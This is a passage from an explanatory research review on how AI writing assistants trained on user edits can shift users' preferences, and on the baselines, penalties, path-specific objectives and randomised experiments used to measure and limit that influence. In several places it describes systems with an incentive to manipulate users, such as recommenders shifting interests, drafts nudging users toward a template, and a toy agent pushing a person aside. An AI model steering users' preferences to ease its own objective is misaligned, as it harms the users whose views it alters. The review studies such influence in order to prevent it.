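Initial preferences also go out of date for reasons unrelated to taste. If the shop starts refunding customers for late parcels, an email that the employee would have written in January is wrong in June. The developer then has to estimate how she would write the email with today's facts but her taste from January.

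Training could make any errors in these estimates worse, because it searches for drafts that the user model scores highly, and some drafts will score highly only because the model is wrong about them.

### A test with real writers

The nearest test with real people is Study 3 by Röttger and colleagues, who tried to stop AI models from making writers seem more politically extreme. The 769 writers followed the procedure of Study 1, with the AI always working from their bullet points. For each writer, one AI paragraph came from the usual prompt, one from a prompt with 113 extra words telling the model to preserve the writer's stance, and one from a selection procedure. A separate group of 2,543 readers rated the results.

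The selection procedure relied on two reward models, which the researchers had trained on the ratings from Study 1. One predicted where readers would place an AI paragraph's stance on a scale from 0 to 100. The other predicted, from the bullet points alone, where they would place the paragraph the writer had written herself. The AI model produced several candidates, and the procedure calculated for each candidate $y_k$

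$$\delta_k = |f_{\text{para}}(y_k) - 50| - |f_{\text{bullet}}(b) - 50|,$$

where $f_{\text{para}}$ and $f_{\text{bullet}}$ are the two predictions and $b$ stands for the bullet points. A positive $\delta_k$ means that the candidate would seem more extreme than the writer's own text. The procedure chose the candidate with the smallest weighted difference, multiplying $|\delta_k|$ by 0.688 if the candidate was more extreme and by 0.448 if it wasn't. The weights reflect how many writers in Study 1 had objected to each kind of distortion.

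For example, suppose the writer's own paragraph has a predicted stance of 70, which is 20 points from the middle. A candidate at 78 has a weighted difference of $0.688 \times 8 = 5.5$, and one at 59 has $0.448 \times 11 = 4.9$. The procedure picks the one at 59, although the other is closer. (The formula would also accept a paragraph at 30, on the opposite side of the issue, so it relies on the AI model to argue for the right side.)

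With the usual prompt, AI paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. The extra instruction reduced this to 6.2 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The selection procedure reduced it to 3.4 points, a cut of 54.6%, even though its predictions for the writers' own paragraphs were off by 9.3 points on average, more than the distortion itself. Errors that large can mostly cancel out across many writers and still leave individual writers misrepresented.

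The share of writers who strictly preferred the AI paragraph to their own fell from 58.9% to 48.8%, probably because the procedure also reduced distortions that writers welcome. The AI's boosts to writers' apparent confidence and clarity shrank by about 27% each, and its boost to their apparent knowledge shrank by 17%. Readers tend to see confident, clear paragraphs as more extreme, so selecting against paragraphs that seem extreme also selects against confident, clear ones.

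Less distortion may also make a text less persuasive. In two further studies, Röttger and colleagues gave readers paragraphs from Study 1. The AI's paragraphs moved readers' opinions 2.9 points further than the writers' own when the AI had greatly changed readers' impression of the writer, but there was no significant difference when it had changed that impression little. Someone who wants to persuade would therefore have a reason to turn off such a correction, and the company that sells the assistant would have little reason to enable it.

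The selection procedure shows that a developer can use unaided text as a baseline without asking writers for it each time. After training on about 3,400 sets of bullet points, the reward model could predict from a writer's notes how her own paragraph would come across. But the procedure penalises distortion of a text and not changes in the writer. If months of using an assistant had made her views more extreme, her own paragraphs would be more extreme too, and so would a baseline updated to match them.

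### Changes that people would welcome

A penalty may hold people to preferences they would gladly give up. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues examined the earlier method's two baselines more critically. They describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient wants at the start and keeps serving those wishes. If the patient starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them even when he would later have questioned them.

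Serving a person's initial preferences can even change them for the worse. One example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that follows this ambition encourages him to become one, and he then hates the life. The assistant still does well by his initial preferences every day afterwards, because he is living as the poet he wanted to be.

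Using natural preference shifts as the baseline is more lenient because the system isn't penalised for changes that would have happened anyway. But it gets no credit for helping someone improve beyond that. A writing assistant that taught its user to be concise would be penalised if she would otherwise have stayed wordy.

The penalty doesn't freeze people's preferences completely, because the system can still cause a change if it improves the user's results, judged by her new preferences, enough to outweigh the penalty. But the penalty is the same for good and bad changes. Carroll and colleagues show that the same numbers can fit a harmful influence or a welcome one, depending on the story attached to them. In the template example, 40, 20 and 5 edits could come from a user who gave in to a bland template or from one who learned a better way to write.

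They suggest letting people state preferences about how their own preferences change, though the mathematics can't yet express these directly. A user might tell the assistant to teach her a more formal style but leave her political opinions alone. The developer could then drop the penalty for changing her style preferences and keep it for changing her political opinions.

### Whether any baseline is neutral

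A random recommender still influences people. In the 2022 simulation, users who saw random lists drifted away from their starting point, in roughly the opposite direction to users of the unpenalised systems. The contents of a random list also depend on the catalogue. Similarly, a random draft comes from a language model with its own tendencies, and even an employee who writes without an assistant reads emails that other people's assistants wrote. Kanwal and Tran accept that the right baseline depends on culture and on a person's stage of development.

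A baseline that isn't neutral can still be useful if the developer states it and checks whether another baseline would change the decision. In the simulation, the four recommenders rank in the same order by initial preferences as by preferences under random lists, so switching between those two baselines would not have changed the decision. The order by current preferences is quite different, with the penalised reinforcement learner last instead of first. When two reasonable baselines give different results, as they do for the 43 employees who want the closing line, the developer at least knows that the result depends on an assumption.

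Preferences also change when no AI system is involved. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 participants in the analysis completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the trade-offs were harder.

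Some participants gradually relied more on the one factor that mattered most to them, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each factor. The records couldn't show whether the first group had worked out what they believed or had become tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from people working out their beliefs and ignore changes that come from tiredness, but that choices alone don't provide enough information to tell the two apart.

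A developer who compared each user only with her own earlier preferences would penalise the assistant for this instability. A comparison group largely solves the problem, because random changes mostly cancel over many people and any common trend should appear in both groups. But the comparison only measures the effect on a group, so a developer could show that an assistant makes its users more formal without knowing which of them it has changed. The kidney study also covers only days, and preferences about closing lines may be more or less stable than moral judgements.

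### Who decides which influence is legitimate

Using safe shifts still requires a moral judgement, because someone has to decide which shifts are safe. The classifier that Sharma and colleagues used on conversations with Claude instead flags cases where the AI changes a user's sense of right and wrong in ways that don't reflect her "authentic values", including cases where she adopts a confident moral verdict without thinking it through. This is closer to what people usually mean by manipulation, but it relies on a language model to judge which values are authentically hers, often from a single conversation.

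Users could be asked about some of this directly. In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026),

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports that 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively tries to influence people. Many of them wanted to make their own decisions, and others were worried about bias. Of those it quotes on bias, some objected to a Western or Eurocentric slant and others to a "woke/liberal" one, so they would probably also disagree about which baseline is fair. The answers concern deliberate persuasion and don't show how people feel about a gradual drift in preferences that nobody intended.

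A company that sets the baseline for its own product has a conflict of interest, because a lenient baseline makes the product look harmless. If the company published the baseline and the results under at least one alternative, outsiders could check whether the baseline is lenient.

### Removing the incentive instead of pricing the effect

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, avoid setting a penalty for preference change. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. Users' preferences are their main example. An action can affect a system's reward through the delicate part or by other routes, and they train the system only on the effect through the other routes.

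In practice, the developer picks a default action, $\bar{a}$, and estimates how preferences would develop after it, $Z_{\bar{a}}$. The system then chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})\right],$$

which is the reward it would get from $a$ if preferences developed as they would have after the default.

For the letter assistant, the default could be to follow the user's own style. During training, the value of pushing the template is calculated as if she would keep her style whatever the assistant does. Template letters would then need 40 edits each for as long as she writes, compared with 20 for letters in her own style, so pushing the template never reduces her editing. The developer also doesn't have to choose a penalty weight, which would have left the incentive in place if set below 0.75.

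The system can still respond to changes it didn't try to cause. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, which is worth 10 points, and the long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long one. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the second agent takes the short path too. Similarly, if a new employer required the template, the assistant would start using it, whereas a penalty based on initial preferences would still count against using it.

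This method still has the problem of choosing a baseline. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate how preferences would have developed: simulate a trusted policy, write down a rule for how preferences usually change, or assume they don't change. They also point out that, beyond a single step, experiments can't measure the required quantity without further assumptions. The user would have to receive the template while her preferences developed as if she hadn't, which never happens. The developer therefore needs a model of the user here too.

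Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built, treating readers' interests as delicate but allowing the system to influence their loyalty to the site. All three baselines slowed the change in interests by a similar amount, without much loss of accuracy. But interests still changed, as they did somewhat even when the recommendations were random. They conclude that removing the incentive is enough only if side effects are unlikely to be harmful, which is hard to prove.

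The closing-line example does not meet this condition. Plain imitation gives the model no incentive to change anyone's preferences, so a path-specific objective would have no such incentive to remove. Another 23 employees would still come to want the line. A large enough penalty on changes in preference could lead the model to leave the line out of its drafts, but then the 20 employees who wanted it from the start would have to type it themselves.

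## Collecting edits so that the draft's influence can be measured

An ordinary edit log doesn't show what the same employee would have sent after seeing a different draft, or no draft. Hardt's two-step estimate recovers some of this information from successive models, but a developer can get better evidence by randomly choosing which draft, if any, some users see.

### Four ways to supply the missing comparison

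Withholding the draft in a random share of tasks gives the most complete comparison. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* with 81 people who wrote personal texts such as wedding vows and apologies. Participants planned the details of every text, then wrote some of the texts, chosen at random, alone. For the others, a language model turned the plan into a draft, which participants edited to sound like themselves.

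Because each participant wrote both unaided and edited texts, the researchers could compare the two. On an automatic measure of style, editing moved the drafts towards the participant's unaided writing, but the edited texts were still much closer to AI text. They were also closer to other people's edited texts than to the participant's own unaided ones. Participants nevertheless felt that the edited texts represented their style as well as the unaided ones did, so a developer can't replace the comparison by asking users whether a text sounds like them.

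A group without drafts also shows how much similarity comes from the task. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), 47 people each wrote two texts about a short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The researchers compared the unaided texts with the suggestion, which those writers had never seen. For similarity in meaning, the unaided texts scored 0.64 and the assisted ones 0.68, a difference that was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the 0.68 therefore came from writing about the same story. For matching sentiment, the scores were 0.04 and 0.09, a clear difference.

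When a product withholds drafts, users lose some of the help they signed up for. If it withholds 5% of its drafts, someone who sends 40 emails a week writes two of them without help. Out of 10,000 emails, 500 would be unaided, which is enough to estimate a rate of 20% to within about 3.5 percentage points. The product has to choose these emails at random, because people who switch off drafts themselves may do so for the emails that matter most to them.

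Varying one feature of the draft inconveniences users less than withholding the draft. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) used both methods in a study of people writing on a phone keyboard. One group got no suggestions. The rest got suggestions that either followed a gender stereotype or went against it, chosen at random for each task. The researchers mixed the two because people who saw only one kind might have noticed and changed how they wrote. A writing assistant could vary its greeting, length and closing line independently in the same drafts. Some users would get a version that the developer thinks is worse, and the results would cover only the features she thought to vary.

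An assistant can also ask for a few sentences before it shows a draft. *Ai.llude* (2024) disabled its suggestions until people had written for 15 minutes or reached 150 words. The early text shows what the writer had in mind, but writing it takes time and changes what she does next. *Timing Matters* (2025) compared people who had a language model before they thought of their own ideas with people who had it only afterwards. According to *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing* (2026), ideas resembled the model's more when people used it from the start. Writing first therefore helps reduce a draft's influence, which makes it a poor way to measure how much influence drafts usually have. A few opening sentences also don't show whether the employee would have added a closing line.

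Testing whether an effect lasts requires having users write again later without assistance, which none of these designs does. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 undergraduates write an essay with or without access to AI, then another on the same topic a week later without it. The share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated was 22.2 percentage points higher with access in the first essay, but this effect had disappeared in the second.

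*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) found a more lasting effect among 61 students. Those who used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days still had unusually similar ideas when they worked without it on days 7 and 30. The longer exposure may explain the difference, but the two studies also measured different things, and in the first, access to AI hadn't made the students' essays more alike to begin with. Designs like these require weeks of waiting and a comparison group without the assistant, and some participants won't return.

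### From a 50-point gap to a corrected training set

Suppose a developer puts "Please don't hesitate to reach out with any questions" in a random half of 1,000 drafts. Users keep the line in 350 of the 500 drafts that have it (70%) and add it to 100 of the 500 that don't (20%). The gap of 50 percentage points is the draft's influence on whether the final version includes the line. Because the line was assigned at random, differences between users or customers can't explain the gap, beyond a sampling error of about five points either way.

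Imitation trained on all 1,000 emails would learn to write the line 45% of the time. The developer can use the gap to correct this. Since 20% of users add the line when it is missing, about 100 of the 350 emails that kept it would have had it anyway. She can therefore count each kept line as two sevenths of an example with the line and five sevenths of an example without it. If $p$ is the probability that the new model writes the line, training then maximises

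$$100\log p + 350\left(\tfrac{2}{7}\log p + \tfrac{5}{7}\log(1-p)\right) + 550\log(1-p).$$

This simplifies to $200\log p + 800\log(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.2$. If users and tasks have stayed similar, the developer can apply the same fractions to a much larger log from before the experiment, when every draft had the line.

The correction gets the overall rate right, but it doesn't identify which 250 people kept the line because of the draft, so the new model will leave the line out for some people who want it. The developer could reduce these errors by looking at many emails from each user, since someone who regularly adds the line evidently wants it.

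A draft that omits the line may also affect whether people include it, because an email that looks finished may discourage them from adding anything. Suppose the developer also provides no draft for some emails, and 28% of those emails have the line. Compared with writing from scratch, a draft with the line raises its use by 42 percentage points, and a draft without it lowers its use by 8.

Even an accurate unaided rate may not reflect what users would prefer. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study choices that depend on arbitrary features, such as whether an employer enrols people in a pension plan automatically. They show that, under plausible assumptions, data on these choices can reveal the preferences of people who choose the same option whatever the default.

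In the example, suppose nobody does the opposite of what the draft suggests. Then 20% of users want the line either way and 30% reject it either way, so 40% of the consistent users want it. The other 50% of users go along with whichever draft they get, so their choices don't show which ending they would prefer. The share of all users who would prefer the line could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 70%. To narrow this range, the developer could show some users both endings side by side, with neither already selected.

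The correction can also hide a lasting change in preferences. Suppose that after three months, the drafts have led 20 of every 100 users to go from indifference to wanting the line. These users still keep the line when a draft includes it, so the rate for those drafts remains 70%. But they now add it when it is missing, so the rate for the other drafts rises from 20% to 40%. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 30, and the developer might wrongly conclude that her drafts have less influence.

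Randomising which emails get a draft with a particular line can't show whether the drafts change users' preferences, because the same users write both kinds of email and any change would affect both. The developer would have to randomise users instead. One group could get drafts with the line for three months while another gets drafts without it, and then both groups would write unaided. The results could also provide a baseline for penalising shifts in preference.

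### Corrections during training

A reward model trained on one system's outputs becomes less reliable as the system changes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit the reward model during training without collecting new judgements. They give more weight to old comparisons that the current model would be more likely to produce. If the original model $\pi_1$ wrote both texts, $y_a$ and $y_b$, the weight under the current model $\pi_i$ is

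$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_a \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_a \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_b \mid x)}.$$

This formula doesn't carry over directly to edits because, as Misra and colleagues point out, the model writes only one of the two texts and the user's editing produces the other. If users would still edit any given draft as they did before, their part cancels out and the weight becomes

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}.$$

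In the experiment with 1,000 emails, half the drafts had the closing line. If a new model would write it in 20% of drafts, each old draft with the line gets a weight of $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$, and each draft without it gets $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$. Before anyone uses the new model, the developer can predict from the weighted log that 30% of sent emails will have the line and that users will edit 22% of the drafts. But the weights don't remove the drafts' influence on the edits, and they don't help if every old draft had the line.

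Ackermann and colleagues tested their method on summaries and chatbot answers, not on edits, and used another AI model in place of human judges. With their smallest model, the share of summaries judged better than a reference text rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6% with their method.

The weights may explain only a small part of this gain. The method also changes which earlier model the system has to stay close to. In a separate comparison, that change alone raised the share from 59.6% to 67.5%. Also refitting the reward model once brought it to 68.6%, and refitting it twice brought it to 71.7%. The researchers also flattened the weights so much that a comparison a million times as likely under the new model would count less than 2% more.

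Another correction is to give untouched drafts less weight than edits. In the *Online Appendix* (2018) to their paper, Goldin and Reck describe people who make an active choice only if they expect to gain enough from it. By that reasoning, an untouched draft may show only that a change wasn't worth the effort.

Research on chat logs gives a similar reason to be careful with approval. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that the requests that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised models for going along with inappropriate requests. They therefore trained only on cases where users had objected. Using the content of those objections helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. These findings concern feedback in conversation, and no known study has compared different weights for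 untouched drafts.

The right weight is also hard to guess. In the original closing-line example, 70 of 100 employees leave the draft untouched and 30 delete the line. If each untouched draft counts as much as $v$ edited ones, imitation learns to write the line at a rate of

$$\frac{70v}{70v+30}.$$

A weight of 0.5 gives 54%, and a weight of about 0.11 gives the unaided rate of 20%. If the log were the same but 60 employees wanted the line, the right weight would be 0.64. Only an experiment can show which weight to use. Some systems instead treat untouched text as evidence of what users like. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a language model to infer preferences from the changes a user has "made (or not made)".

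Developers could also keep a share of unaided emails in the training data. This does little on its own, as the earlier calculation showed, but developers can use a few hundred of these emails to work out how to correct the whole log. Researchers have tested mixing human text with a model's own output, but no known study has tested mixing human text with edited drafts. Baumler and colleagues collected both edited and unaided texts from the same people but didn't train a model on them. Amazon tested StalePO on real corrections, but the method steers the model away from old drafts without measuring their influence.

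### Changing what the user sees

An assistant can also influence users less by offering comments instead of a finished text. Lou, Crowley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AnchoredAI* with 22 university students, who each revised four essays by other people. The AI's suggestions appeared in a chat window for two essays and as comments attached to particular passages for the other two. With each interface, students had eight minutes to fix grammar, word choice and style in one essay and eight minutes to improve the structure and argument of another.

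When students fixed grammar and style, they changed 22.5% of the essay with the chat window and 6.8% with comments. They also pasted less text at a time with comments, about 35 words compared with 199 with the chat window. When they revised structure and argument, they again pasted less at a time with comments, but there was no detectable difference in the share of the essay they changed. Students felt more in control with comments but found the work more demanding.

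Smaller changes don't prove that the AI had less influence on the students' judgement, and the study has no unaided revisions for comparison. But comments would make an edit log easier to interpret, because a user who ignores a comment leaves her own words in the text, whereas a user who ignores a line in a draft leaves the AI's. The drawback is that the shop employee would have to write the email before the assistant could comment on it.

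The assistant can also show users what it has inferred about them. *DoubleAgents* (2025) turns edits to emails into plain statements, for example that the user replaced "Best regards" with "Thanks". It instructs the model to ignore changes of content, such as dates, so the employee's "Monday" wouldn't become a preference. If she saw "prefers emails without an offer of help" in her profile, she could correct it.

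Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested such corrections with 899 people, who chose between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. After each choice, some participants saw statements about what they seemed to like. They could keep or remove each statement, or change how strongly it applied. In the dilemmas, both kinds of correction helped the system predict other choices, by 4.5 and 2.3 percentage points. For films, changing the strength helped by 2.6 points, but keeping or removing statements didn't help. Participants still preferred the profiles that included their corrections, so a user's approval of her profile doesn't prove it is accurate.

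The experiment also couldn't show whether seeing the statements influenced later choices, because it compared two models of the same person's choices. Anchoring could cause such an influence, since a user who reads that she likes warm endings may start to leave them in.

Users can also be wrong about their own preferences. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people to compare situations where they might want help with drafting. Participants ranked urgency as the most important reason, but it didn't predict their choices, which depended mainly on how much effort the writing would take. Predictions based on what people said were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for predictions based on how they chose. Developers should therefore treat a user's correction as further evidence about her preferences, but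 still check it against what she does.

### Teaching users to give better feedback

These interfaces are designed to reveal more about what the user wants. A developer could instead change how people give feedback to fit the learning algorithm's assumptions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, with people who compared routes in a simple driving game. One algorithm assumed that people add up the points along each route, and another that they judge how far each route falls short of the best possible decisions.

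Showing people the relevant number or training them to work it out made their answers fit the intended rule better. Rewording the question helped only in some settings. When people learned a rule in one game and then judged routes in another, only the simpler rule of adding up points carried over.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. That is reasonable for their game, because the researchers set the scoring system and taught it to everyone. Emails have no such scoring system, so a developer can't assume that an instruction leaves users' preferences unchanged.

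If an assistant tells users, "Delete anything you wouldn't have written yourself," an untouched line becomes better evidence of what a user would write. Telling them, "Our drafts follow best practice, so change only errors," also makes the data fit an algorithm that treats untouched text as approved, but by discouraging edits. The first instruction is much easier to justify, provided that users know why they are seeing it and can ignore it. The developer should also show the first instruction to a random half of users and check later whether the two groups differ in the emails they write without the assistant.

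Telling users that the system will learn from their edits may change how they edit. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers because they believed a system would learn from them. Users should still know about the training, and the developer can measure the effect by varying how prominently the assistant mentions it.

### Figures worth tracking

An operator could track the share of drafts that users edit, which also gives the share they leave untouched, and the distance between assisted and unaided text. The operator could also record how much users change, but this figure will be unstable if most drafts go out untouched. Röttger and colleagues planned to analyse the amount of editing, but edits were much rarer and smaller than expected, so they recorded only whether a writer had made any.

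How far edited text seems from unaided text also depends on what the operator measures. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that when people edited AI-assisted stories, the wording became more varied, but the style and narrative structure remained more alike than in stories written without AI. Counting changed words would miss this similarity, as well as the influence that Bhat and colleagues found on text that people type themselves.

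Showing users the distance between their text and the AI's could change that distance. When Welzel and Vincent gave four students a live score of how similar their text was to the AI's, one tried to lower the score, while another decided they could rely on the AI more.

Suppose every draft has the closing line, and 30 of 100 employees delete it. A few months later, only 20% of drafts need an edit. The table gives three possible reasons.

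| What happened | Drafts edited | Sent emails with the line | Unaided emails with the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 70% | 20% |
| The assistant learned to omit the line for ten people who dislike it | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| Ten people who disliked the line came to want it | 20% | 80% | 30% |
| Ten people still dislike the line but stopped deleting it | 20% | 80% | 20% |

The edit rate falls by ten points in every case, although the assistant improved in only one. When people give up deleting the line, the gap between sent and unaided emails grows from 50 points to 60, so the operator can detect this case. But the gap stays at 50 both when the assistant improves and when people's preferences change. To tell these two cases apart, the operator has to compare today's unaided emails with emails from before the assistant was introduced, or from people who never used it.
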